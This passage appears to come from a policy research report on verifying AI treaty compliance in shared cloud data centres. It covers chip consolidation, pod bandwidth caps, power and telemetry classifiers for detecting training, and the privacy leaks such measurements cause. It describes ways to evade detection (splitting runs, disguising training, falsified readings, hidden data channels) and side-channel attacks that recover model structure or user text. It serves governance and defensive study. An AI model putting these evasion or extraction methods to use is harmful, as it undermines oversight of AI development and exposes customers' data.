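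Separation would also make some measurements more useful. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors learn little from a power reading for a whole site if power-hungry work unrelated to AI is running there too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the draw of 10,000 H100-class accelerators at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the hypothetical zone's 40,000 accelerators would draw about 40 megawatts, and the suspect tenant's 800 would draw about 0.8. If ordinary servers on the same site drew another 20 megawatts, and their demand varied by 10% over a day, that 2-megawatt swing could hide the suspect's whole run. Moving the ordinary servers elsewhere would remove the swing, but the site's meter would still combine the suspect's 0.8 megawatts with the other AI tenants' 39.2.

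### Chip consolidation in MIRI's draft

Article V of MIRI's draft agreement would regulate groups of chips above a 16-H100 threshold, which Scher and colleagues call covered chip clusters. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to bring all its clusters into facilities that it has declared to the treaty's agency and that other countries can monitor. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the agency could tell it to consolidate further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found chip consolidation only in this one.

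The drafters chose a threshold of 16 H100 chips because a cluster of that size is of little use for a forbidden run. At half its peak 8-bit speed, it would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. The threshold would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

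Article V sets a much weaker requirement for separating AI from other computing. Countries need only "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with unrelated hardware. The drafters cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But they write that separation is "not strictly necessary". Mixed sites are common, and changing them might be more trouble than monitoring the AI chips where they are. A commercial region could therefore comply by declaring itself, without separating its tenants.

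### What inspectors would look for instead

Under a cap on training, inspectors would have to show what a large cluster in a shared hall computed to prove a violation. If a treaty banned large clusters from shared halls, the cluster itself would be the violation, and inspectors could prove it by counting accelerators and tracing the cables between them, without reading disks or recording traffic.

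Banning large clusters from shared halls would settle some cases that a cap on training compute leaves open. The suspect tenant's 800 accelerators could have performed more or fewer than 10²⁴ operations over the 36 days, depending on how busy they were. Under a ban on clusters of more than 500 accelerators, for example, their utilisation wouldn't matter. But inspectors would have shown only that the tenant had put its machines in the wrong place. The tenant might have been running a finished model or a weather simulation, so a treaty would need a milder penalty for a misplaced cluster than for a forbidden training run.

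The ban would also need a size limit that matched the cap. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year. The number needed to reach MIRI's limit in a year is therefore

10²⁴ ÷ (1.25 × 10²²) = 80 accelerators.

The average tenant in the hypothetical zone has 200 accelerators. A ban strict enough to stop year-long runs from exceeding MIRI's cap would push nearly every AI tenant out of the shared halls, including tenants who have never trained a large model. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 8,000 accelerators, and only the largest customers would have to move.

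### Costs for providers and customers

Providers make money by renting the same machines to one customer after another. If the suspect tenant had to have a network cluster of 1,000 accelerators to itself, the 200 it didn't use would stand idle unless the provider could build clusters to fit. Customers might also have to send data further. Some of Google's AI zones are far from the ordinary zones they belong to, which suggests that many customers can tolerate the distance, but those customers chose the arrangement.

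Customers who already rent would lose least. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification depends on where the chips are, not who owns or uses them, so people could keep using centralised chips through the cloud. Scher and colleagues likewise propose that owners of small clusters keep their chips but move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which the researchers don't consider overly burdensome. A university department with three eight-accelerator servers might disagree, because it would exceed the threshold and have to send its research data to someone else's building.

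Existing sites pose a timing problem. The drafters expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but acknowledge that consolidation could take longer if countries first had to build more space. Their 120-day deadline is plausible partly because large sites can stay where they are. If a treaty also required separation from other computing, the work would take one to two years by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, or three to six times the deadline. The drafters consider a staged timetable that starts with the largest sites, but warn that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips. They suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners.

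An AI-only building can still have many tenants. Moving the ordinary servers out of one building in the hypothetical zone would leave about 47 bystander tenants there, because they all rent accelerators. Separation would protect a bank that runs its payments on ordinary servers, but not an AI company whose model weights sit in the rack next to the suspect's. To protect that company, the provider would have to give large tenants their own halls or buildings.

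Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidated chips being easier to watch and, if a country breaks the agreement, to disable. But a government that distrusts its rivals may also object to consolidation because it might not want to give them a list of all its AI sites.

Sensitive government work is harder to place. Scher and Thiergart would keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspectors might learn military secrets while reaching the chips. They give this the same rating of high feasibility within one to two years. Keeping the sites apart doesn't help when the AI work itself is secret. Article VII of MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though the drafters admit that other countries might think this unfair. A government planning to break the agreement would also have a reason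 to call its site sensitive.

### How much large training is already separate

There is little public evidence on how much AI training happens in dedicated sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has catalogued large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it identified house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalogue shows that large AI sites are an established kind of building, but the 15% figure is not an estimate of the share of training done in dedicated sites. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, and the figure doesn't separate training from other uses or single-tenant sites from multi-tenant ones. The other 85% of chips could be in shared regions or in AI-only sites that the catalogue missed.

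A separation rule would build on existing industry practice, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues still described AI chips as often sharing sites with other hardware. Nobody appears to have published a count of the large runs that would have to move.

### Why inspectors would still need access to shared regions

A ban on large runs in shared halls would give a violator a reason to put one there, because inspectors would concentrate on the declared AI sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI chips are easy to hide among other computers, and a commercial region has plenty of non-AI computers.

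Satellites would be little help. Koopmanschap and Barten find that they can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, from satellite images because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These findings apply to separate buildings. In a commercial region, even a much larger cluster could go unnoticed from above, because the region would have cooling plant and power lines anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. They also can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a state has deliberately concealed.

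A violator could also hide a large AI run outside shared regions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers undeclared sites on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train a leading model. A violator could even use a declared AI site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the design of such buildings for hidden rooms, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, and also discusses inspecting suspect sites.

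A violator could also keep the number of chips in each building below the size limit. Fifty groups of 16 H100s, in 50 buildings, add up to the suspect tenant's 800. MIRI's draft forbids countries from splitting up clusters or networking small ones to get around the rule, but an inspector who visited one building would find only 16 chips, which is under the limit. To link that group to the other 49, the inspector would need network records or help from the provider.

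Inspectors therefore still need some right to enter shared regions, and MIRI's draft keeps challenge inspections alongside consolidation. Separation would make visits to shared halls less intrusive, and inspectors could make fewer of them. They could check the chips in a random selection of servers and follow the cables, and would need to ask about a tenant's work only if they found a cluster that should not be there.

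### Limiting the links between accelerators

A provider could also separate accelerators without moving them to another building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to stop people from combining chips into a large training cluster. One puts a fixed set of chips in a pod, with fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect, or on the total bandwidth between them.

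Scher and Thiergart would make pods from existing chips by changing the network equipment. A physical switch would limit each pod's outside link to a low speed, and inspectors could check the switch in person and by camera without seeing any code. They rate this as highly feasible in less than two years.

The method relies on the difference between the data that training and inference send between pods. Scher and Thiergart take Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, as their example. In a common form of training, each pod works on different data and calculates a correction for every parameter. The pods then combine their corrections before starting the next batch, in this case every 6.2 seconds. Each correction takes up two bytes, so a pod has to send

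405 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 131 × 10⁹ bytes a second,

and receive as much. Inference needs far less, because only text goes in and out.

| Use of a pod of 128 H100s | Outside traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training across pods | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Training across pods, with corrections compressed and combined less often | about 13 megabytes a second |
| Illustrative limit | 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) |
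| Text inference | at most about 85 kilobytes a second |

The second row is for a violator who compresses the corrections a hundredfold and combines them one-hundredth as often. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably possible. Even then, the limit would make training across pods about 100 times slower. They stress that these numbers are only illustrative, and that better methods of distributed training could force regulators to lower the limit.

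The limit would also slow lawful work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow an occasional fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. A violator could use that opening to combine corrections, but each pod would have to process about 28,000 batches between openings, and the experiments they cite went up to 500 batches. Services that generate images or video might exceed the limit, and each pod might need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. In the hypothetical zone, the average tenant could no longer train one model across all 200 of its accelerators. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could replace the network equipment.

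Pods of 128 would also be too large to enforce MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, a single pod could reach that cap in about 228 days without using its outside link, though it would need more than 60 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶. A pod of 16 would take about five years to reach MIRI's cap, but pods that small would make inference with the largest models less efficient.

Changes in how companies train models could weaken the method further. Scher and Thiergart worry that most of the computation might one day go into inference, with models generating training data. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way, because the model produces many attempts for each update to its parameters. Hundreds of pods could generate text at full speed and send it to one pod for training, and the traffic from each generating pod would look like an ordinary chatbot's.

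## Can a prohibited run be recognised without reading customer data?

Counting accelerators and tracing the cables between them doesn't show inspectors what the accelerators are computing. Inspectors could find out by opening a tenant's files, but a less intrusive option is content-blind measurement, which means reading power, utilisation or traffic volume without opening the tenant's data.

This is the first question on which the four approaches differ. Provider reporting depends on such measurements, though Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Managed access would also benefit, because inspectors could test a server without looking at its contents. Cankaya's plan for sealed evidence relies more on repeating the computation. A ban on large clusters in shared halls would let inspectors prove a breach without knowing what the cluster was doing.

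### Why training and inference look different

During inference, an accelerator runs data forward through the model to get an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The accelerator then updates the parameters. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, two of them for the forward pass. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 48 billion operations per token during training and 16 billion during inference.

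A high energy reading doesn't prove that a chip is training. Extra arithmetic takes extra energy, and a busy chip that only reads text will use about as much energy as one that trains if it reads three times as much. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't prove it either. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work on one type of H100, and 101 of them had a balance within the range typical of training.

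The pattern of power draw over time is more informative. On a single chip during training, the parameter update stands out most because the chip is mainly moving numbers in and out of memory and draws less current. In a large cluster, power also drops each time the accelerators stop computing to exchange results. The drop is about 30% in published measurements, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference servers usually take requests as they arrive, so the mix of work keeps changing and power draw has no steady rhythm.

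### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide. They cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory use, how busy the processor and memory are, and data flowing to and from the rest of the server. Software reads them once a second without slowing the job. These are basic management readings, not the detailed performance counters that Nvidia's confidential mode turns off. However, nobody appears to have tested the method with that mode on.

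The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre accelerator newer than the H100. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The researchers used these readings to build a classifier of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training.

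The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows in the test. It flagged 98.9% of the windows from training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. No run supplied windows to both the classifier's training data and its test data, so it couldn't score well just by memorising runs. The researchers also left each GPU model out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy was at least 99.4% for every model.

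Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the result. In the illustrative inspection, a single team had about 34 minutes for each server, so the measurement itself would take little of that time.

However, the largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, while the suspect tenant in the hypothetical zone has 100 such servers working together. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the servers have to communicate so much, but they didn't test any. They also left out chatbots serving many users at once, which account for a large part of AI tenants' work in a commercial cloud.

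### When inspectors suspect the operator

The provider can read the counters on its own servers, and a tenant who controls only its own software can't easily change them. If inspectors suspect the provider as well, the provider controls the software that reads the counters and could send them false readings, which a better classifier would not fix. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings before sending them, and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

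In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor that inspectors could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cable, so it needs no software on the server.

The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, each recorded during inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work, including recordings of models it had never seen. It was right 97% of the time. Always guessing training would have scored 55%.

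This is good evidence that the current alone carries enough information, but it comes from a single chip. The inference recordings also covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. Reading a prompt closely resembles the forward pass of training, so in one respect the researchers chose a hard comparison, but they didn't show how the classifier would perform on a chatbot that spends much of its time generating answers.

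Deliberate disguise lowers detection. In the hardest cases, classifiers trained on other disguises caught only 43–87% with the counters and 48–88% with the probe. These figures are from before Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule designed for their hardest case.

Installing a probe would also be more intrusive than taking a software reading. To test every accelerator in the earlier sample of 147 servers, inspectors would need access to the power supplies of 1,176 chips, many of them belonging to bystander tenants. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their method needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar current readings to check what operators have declared.

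A power meter on a rack or building would work without touching the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one that looks for the regular rhythm of training in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The meter has to take a reading at least twice a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary one-second average can erase the signal, because the high and low parts of each cycle cancel out. The method detected at least 96% of the runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, using five minutes of data and with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

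In those simulations, the suspect run took 90% of the AI load. The method also found every run in tests where the run's share of that load was as low as 20%. The suspect tenant's 800 accelerators make up 80% of the chips in their network cluster and 40% in their hall, but only 8% in the building and 2% in the zone. A meter on the cluster or hall might therefore work, but the tenant's shares of the building and zone are below the tested range.

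The larger problem is that other tenants in a shared building train models too. A building meter could correctly detect training every day without showing whose it was. Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, and that large batches of inference can produce a similar schedule. They also say it can't identify which run a signal belongs to or how large the run is.

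### Thirty false alarms for ten correct ones

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many jobs are not training. Suppose that inspectors test 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training, and that the classifier does as well on jobs as it did on 30-second windows. The expected flags are

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 correct, and 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30 false.

Only about a quarter of the 40 flagged jobs would be training jobs. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the flagged windows were training, because training made up about half of the data. The next table applies the same error rates to different mixes of work.

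| Training jobs among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 30 | 25% |
| 100 | about 99 | about 28 | 78% |
| 500 | about 495 | about 15 | 97% |

Inspectors could reduce false alarms by measuring each job for longer and combining the results. A 36-day job contains 103,680 windows of 30 seconds, so if inspectors treated one flagged window as proof, they would eventually misidentify almost every long inference job as training. Combining the results works well against random errors, but badly when a permitted job resembles training, because the classifier may make the same mistake in every window.

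Kimpson and colleagues combined their results over a simulated day, and their method raised three false alarms in 2,000 cases where no large training run was present. They warn that false alarms in a real facility could be more correlated, for example because the same background load persists for weeks. Inspectors would therefore need to calibrate the method on the site's own readings from periods known to contain no training, but a commercial zone with many AI tenants may never have such a period.

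Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability of training, and its user partly controls the rate of false alarms by choosing how high that probability must be to raise a flag. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider would. Thirty false alarms are a nuisance if inspectors respond to each flag by asking for a utilisation log, but if they open the tenant's files instead, they expose 30 customers' data because of a test meant to avoid that. The measurements may also reveal something about a customer.

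### Training is not a violation

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would only give inspectors a list of everyone who was training, and under most proposals nearly all of them would be training lawfully. A university that fine-tunes a small model would be on the same list as a company that had exceeded the limit.

The inspectors would next have to establish the size of the run. The utilisation counter is of limited help because it records how much of the time a chip is busy, not how many operations it completes. A chip can be busy all day at 30% or 50% of its top speed, and for the suspect tenant that difference would determine whether the run was lawful. Power use gives a rough indication, but Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy sets only a weak limit on the amount of computation if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

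A separate problem is working out which machines belong to the same run. Flags on 100 servers could mean one run across all of them or 100 small ones. Network traffic can help, because accelerators working on the same training job exchange data with one another but not with accelerators on other jobs. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a method for providers who know which machines each tenant rents but not how the tenant divides them into jobs. The method records which accelerators exchange data over a short period, such as a minute. It groups any two that communicate, then merges groups that share an accelerator until each group represents one job.

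*LLMPrism* is meant to diagnose faults, but inspectors could use the same approach without reading the contents of the traffic. In the hypothetical zone, it might show that the suspect's 100 servers form one group, or that four accounts with 25 servers each are working together. Data that stays inside a server doesn't pass through the switches, but this matters little for a run spread over 100 servers. The method would not link two stages of a run if the tenant trained on one set of machines in March and continued on another in May.

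*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find runs divided over time or between accounts and providers. It compares dividing runs this way to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator.

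The method first classifies each job by three quantities: the most operations it could have performed, its speed, and the bandwidth between its servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, while a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training". The method then adds up the operations of a customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, and does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time, the customer is due for inspection.

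This addresses a gap in the power studies, which classify work on individual machines. It also tolerates mistakes in classifying jobs, because the result is only a reason to inspect, not a finding of guilt. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect an innocent customer than miss a large run, and they consider the extra inspections manageable because few companies can pay for the largest runs.

That reasoning depends on a high legal limit. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at individual jobs from 10²⁴ upwards, so that the method can catch a run in up to 100 parts. The same margin under MIRI's limit would mean looking at jobs from 10²² operations. The average tenant in the hypothetical zone has 200 accelerators, which at full speed could reach that level in

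10²² ÷ (200 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 seconds,

or about 14 hours. Nearly every AI tenant would then count as potentially training, and the list of suspects would be almost as long as the customer list.

Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios and have not tested the method on a provider's records. They acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer training methods could allow runs on the scale of the leading models across scattered hardware, which makes it less safe to assume that the parts must communicate much. Inspectors might still find a divided run by examining one part closely. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, evidence at one site could link it to the others and reveal the whole operation. But that evidence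 would come from an inspection, which content-blind measurement was supposed to make unnecessary for most tenants.

Recognising a prohibited run would be easier if an agreement required states to declare their runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking declared work from finding undeclared work. If an operator declares that a cluster does only inference, training of any size there contradicts the declaration. If the declaration allows some training, inspectors still have to measure the run.

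### More picks when recognition is imperfect

The earlier sampling calculation gave 147 random picks for a 95% chance of finding a run on 100 of the zone's 5,000 servers. It assumed that inspectors would recognise the run whenever they picked one of its servers. If they recognise it with probability q, they need to pick approximately

147 ÷ q

servers. At half, this comes to 294, or about 300. At 43%, the bottom of the range for classifiers that had learned from other disguises, it comes to about 342. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did far worse on some disguises before it had learned from any, and inspectors using it would have needed many more picks. At 98.9%, the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's main test, inspectors would need only two more than the original 147.

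Doubling the sample would also disturb more bystander tenants. If they were average-sized and their servers were scattered through the zone, it would reach about 154 of the 199, up from just over 100. The larger sample would include about six of the run's servers, of which inspectors would recognise three. If none of the other 288 servers were training, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would add about nine false flags, giving inspectors about 12 servers to follow up.

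Shavit proposes chips that occasionally save copies of the model, and shows that under this scheme a violator can't reduce the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time. His proof assumes that inspectors recognise a saved copy when they find one, but they can't be as certain of recognising a prohibited run from power readings.

Dividing by q also assumes that each server gives inspectors an independent chance to recognise the run. Servers in one training run do almost identical work, so whatever causes the classifier to miss the run on one server may cause it to miss the run on all of them. In that case, picking 300 servers would be no better than picking 150, and inspectors would learn more from a second kind of measurement, such as network traffic, on the servers they had already picked.

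### The missing trial in a shared hall

No published trial appears to have tested these methods in a working data hall with many tenants. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Kimpson and colleagues relied on simulations because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. They plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Seferis and Fist note that the records some providers have published don't represent the training of leading models.

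A useful trial would cover at least several hundred servers and dozens of tenants, running chatbots with many simultaneous users, ordinary cloud work, and lawful training runs of different sizes. The people reading the meters should not know where the training was. They would have to report how many runs they found, which servers and how many operations each run used, and how many innocent jobs they flagged. Without the last figure, negotiators can't estimate how many uninvolved tenants an inspection would affect.

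*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and for outside teams to try to defeat the proposed methods. A provider could start a pilot without a treaty, using its own training jobs, whose size and location it already knows. Customers who agreed to take part could supply the rest of the workload.

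## What measurements reveal about other customers

According to Rahman and Tajdari, their method avoids the legal and ethical objections to inspecting private data in a shared cloud because it detects whether a GPU is training without access to the model, the training data or the code. If they are right, inspectors could measure any number of other customers' servers without raising these objections. But power and traffic readings are physical traces of a customer's work, and security researchers have recovered secrets from similar traces.

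A measurement can expose a customer's data, such as patient records or chatbot conversations. It can expose facts about a model, such as its structure or parameters. It can also expose business facts, such as how many accelerators a company rents and when it trains models. The risk depends largely on how often inspectors take readings and how close they get to the chip's internal workings.

### Slow readings and fast ones

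Readings taken once a second are too sparse to contain much of a customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, at a generous 16 bits each, produce 144 bits a second. By comparison, the language model gpt-oss-20b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so identifying one token takes up to

log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits.

If an accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second, its output takes up to 17,600 bits a second, more than 120 times what the counters record. Text can't be compressed nearly enough to fit. The counters could still reveal a single fact, for example that a customer's machines became busy at 2 a.m.

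Faster signals can reveal facts about a model. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that the magnetic signal around a GPU's power cable reveals the network's structure. Gargiulo and Kulp put their own probe on the same kind of cable. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered model parameters from signals measured close to the chip, and could still detect some leakage a metre away through glass. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reconstructed the structure of models from up to 6 metres away. They used consumer GPUs, and measurements would be much noisier in a hall with 2,000 accelerators running at once. Even so, a treaty would have to control which instruments inspectors carry past a bystander's rack, as well as which ones they attach to it.

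Built-in readings carry some risk too. *Energon* (2025) describes how a cloud customer could use a GPU's own power and temperature readings to infer the architecture of a neighbour's model. The sensors cover the whole chip, so a provider that divides a GPU among several tenants can't give each one a separate reading. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test in which software with access to only a small slice of a GPU could read the power draw of the entire device. An inspector who measured a suspect's slice would therefore also measure the neighbours' work. In that study's main experiments, the researchers took readings every 20 milliseconds, 50 times as often as Rahman and Tajdari. The problem mostly affects small customers, because tenants with large training jobs tend to rent whole servers. Small customers' neighbours may already be able to take such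 readings, but a treaty could give a foreign government months of them.

The difference between a total and a detailed record is especially large for network traffic. A chatbot usually sends its answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on those two features to identify questions about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models and estimated that, for 17 of them, the classifiers would find 5–20% of the target conversations without flagging any others, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They also found that padding the packets, sending words in batches and adding decoy packets each helped, but none gave complete protection.

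This attack needs the sequence of packets, which a packet log would record but a meter that reports bytes per minute would not. Cankaya's sealed-evidence system might expose similar information through the arrival times of its hashes, unless the taps sent them at a steady rate.

### User text from internal signals

A signal can reveal a customer's data even if it contains no words. The clearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In gpt-oss-20b, the router chooses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those choices. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly in 32-token passages from the web.

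The routing choices contain more than enough information to identify a token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the record of these choices holds at most 206 bits per token. Much of that may not help to identify the token, but 17.6 bits would be enough.

Nuriyev and Kulp worked under favourable conditions, with the full routing record from all 24 layers and a decoder trained on 100 million tokens from the same model. They did not measure accuracy with incomplete records or on other models, and did not systematically test long passages. Adding errors to the record reduced accuracy but did not eliminate the leak. *MoEcho* (Ding and Xu, 2025) addresses how an attacker could obtain the routing record, and shows that routing can leave traces in shared hardware.

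A once-a-second power reading is very different from a routing record because it blends the processing of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp's result matters more for inspectors who want detailed internal logs or repeat part of a tenant's computation. Nuriyev and Kulp advise providers to protect routing records as carefully as the text itself, and a treaty could require the same of inspectors.

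| Measurement | Customers' data | Facts about a model | Business facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and utilisation once a second | Very little | Possibly some of the architecture | When machines are busy, and how busy |
| Fast power or electromagnetic signals | Possible where they reveal routing | Structure and, close to the chip, parameters | The same, in finer detail |
| Total traffic per minute | Very little | Little | How active a service is |
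| Size and timing of each packet | Topics of some chatbot conversations | Not the aim of the attack described above | How active a service is, in finer detail |
| Expert choices inside a model | Most of the text in short passages | Which experts the model uses | Amount of text processed |

Slow readings protect customers' data far better than they protect business facts. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, warned that even a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Patterns of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images, hiring notices and publications to estimate when the laboratory's next model is due.

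### What the protections cost in evidence

When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. They found that training and inference differ most clearly at frequencies below 200 cycles a second, so a slower probe might also work. They did not test how much the slower recordings would still reveal about a model. Some instruments can be too slow, however. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated can miss the rhythm of training if it averages over a full second.

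A device can also process the recording on site and release only the result. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe collects about 50 million readings in five seconds. Their classifier reduces these to 30 numbers and then to a single label. Inspectors need only the label, so the device could delete everything else.

Deleting the original waveforms would prevent inspectors from going back to check for something they missed. Gargiulo and Kulp's most difficult disguise hid short training updates in a long stream of inference. To catch it, they added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power, which raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%. The rule needs the original waveform, so inspectors who had kept only the 30 numbers could not apply it to old measurements.

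Rahman and Tajdari found something similar. When they designed disguises with full knowledge of their classifier, up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection, but the classifier caught all of the disguises after they retrained it on them. Inspectors who had destroyed their raw recordings would never learn what the earlier version had missed. But if inspectors kept the recordings, a government could analyse them years later with better software, and Daley argues that states will consider this before they agree to monitoring. The two sides could compromise by locking the recordings in an on-site store that neither could open alone and destroying them on a fixed date, though bystanders would be at risk until then.

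Pseudonyms replace customers' names with codes, but a customer may be recognisable from its size. If only one company in a zone rents 5,000 accelerators, a code will not hide its identity for long. The provider could make customers harder to follow by changing the codes every day, but inspectors would then find it harder to add up the operations in a long run. The suspect tenant's run of 10²⁴ operations over 36 days would look like 36 unrelated jobs of about 2.8 × 10²² operations each. The codes would also hide common ownership, which inspectors need to know about if one company has opened several accounts.

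### Equipment that carries data out

An on-site device keeps raw recordings in the building only if it has no hidden way to send them out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines the opposite threat, in which the operator smuggles data past the inspectors' network taps by radio, sound, power cable or cooling water. It proposes metal enclosures, filters, jamming and surprise hardware inspections to limit hidden channels to a few kilobits a second. MIRI estimates that moving a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

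That limit would protect a large model from dishonest inspectors too, but it would do little for a small customer file. A one-megabyte medical file would take

8,000,000 bits ÷ 5,000 bits a second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. During an 84-hour inspection, the same channel could carry about 189 megabytes. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second, and could unlock far more data than the channel itself could carry.

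MIRI chose its limit to stop secret AI work, not to protect small files, and acknowledges that the monitoring must not expose the operator's secrets. Its conclusions rest on a three-week research sprint, and it expects governments to want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before they trust the design. The design also relies on deterrence, because an operator loses if it is caught cheating even once. Deterrence is less useful for protecting a secret, because a single leak does the damage, and a hospital would gain little from learning a year later that the inspectors had been caught.

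Joint inspection of the equipment would help. MIRI suggests sealing some components in clear resin filled with reflective particles and recording their pattern so that later tampering is visible, but this would not reveal a change made in the factory. The inspectors could also bring several identical devices and let the host choose some at random to take apart.

Being open about the equipment may, however, mean losing some evidence. MIRI suggests keeping the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret so that a violator can't know which signals the sensors would miss. But the host of a shared region would want to know exactly what each sensor could record about its other customers, and a dishonest operator could use that information to make a hidden channel quiet enough to avoid detection.

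### How much a yes or no discloses

An information barrier that returns only yes or no can still disclose something important. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains the strictest standard, zero knowledge, under which the party checking a claim learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals. Even under this standard, confirming the claim "this server is training a model" discloses a business fact about the tenant.

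Repeated questions make this worse. In the hypothetical zone, asking about every server once an hour for 36 days would produce

5,000 × 24 × 36 = 4.32 million answers.

Anyone who also had the placement record could work out when each AI company had trained and on how many machines.

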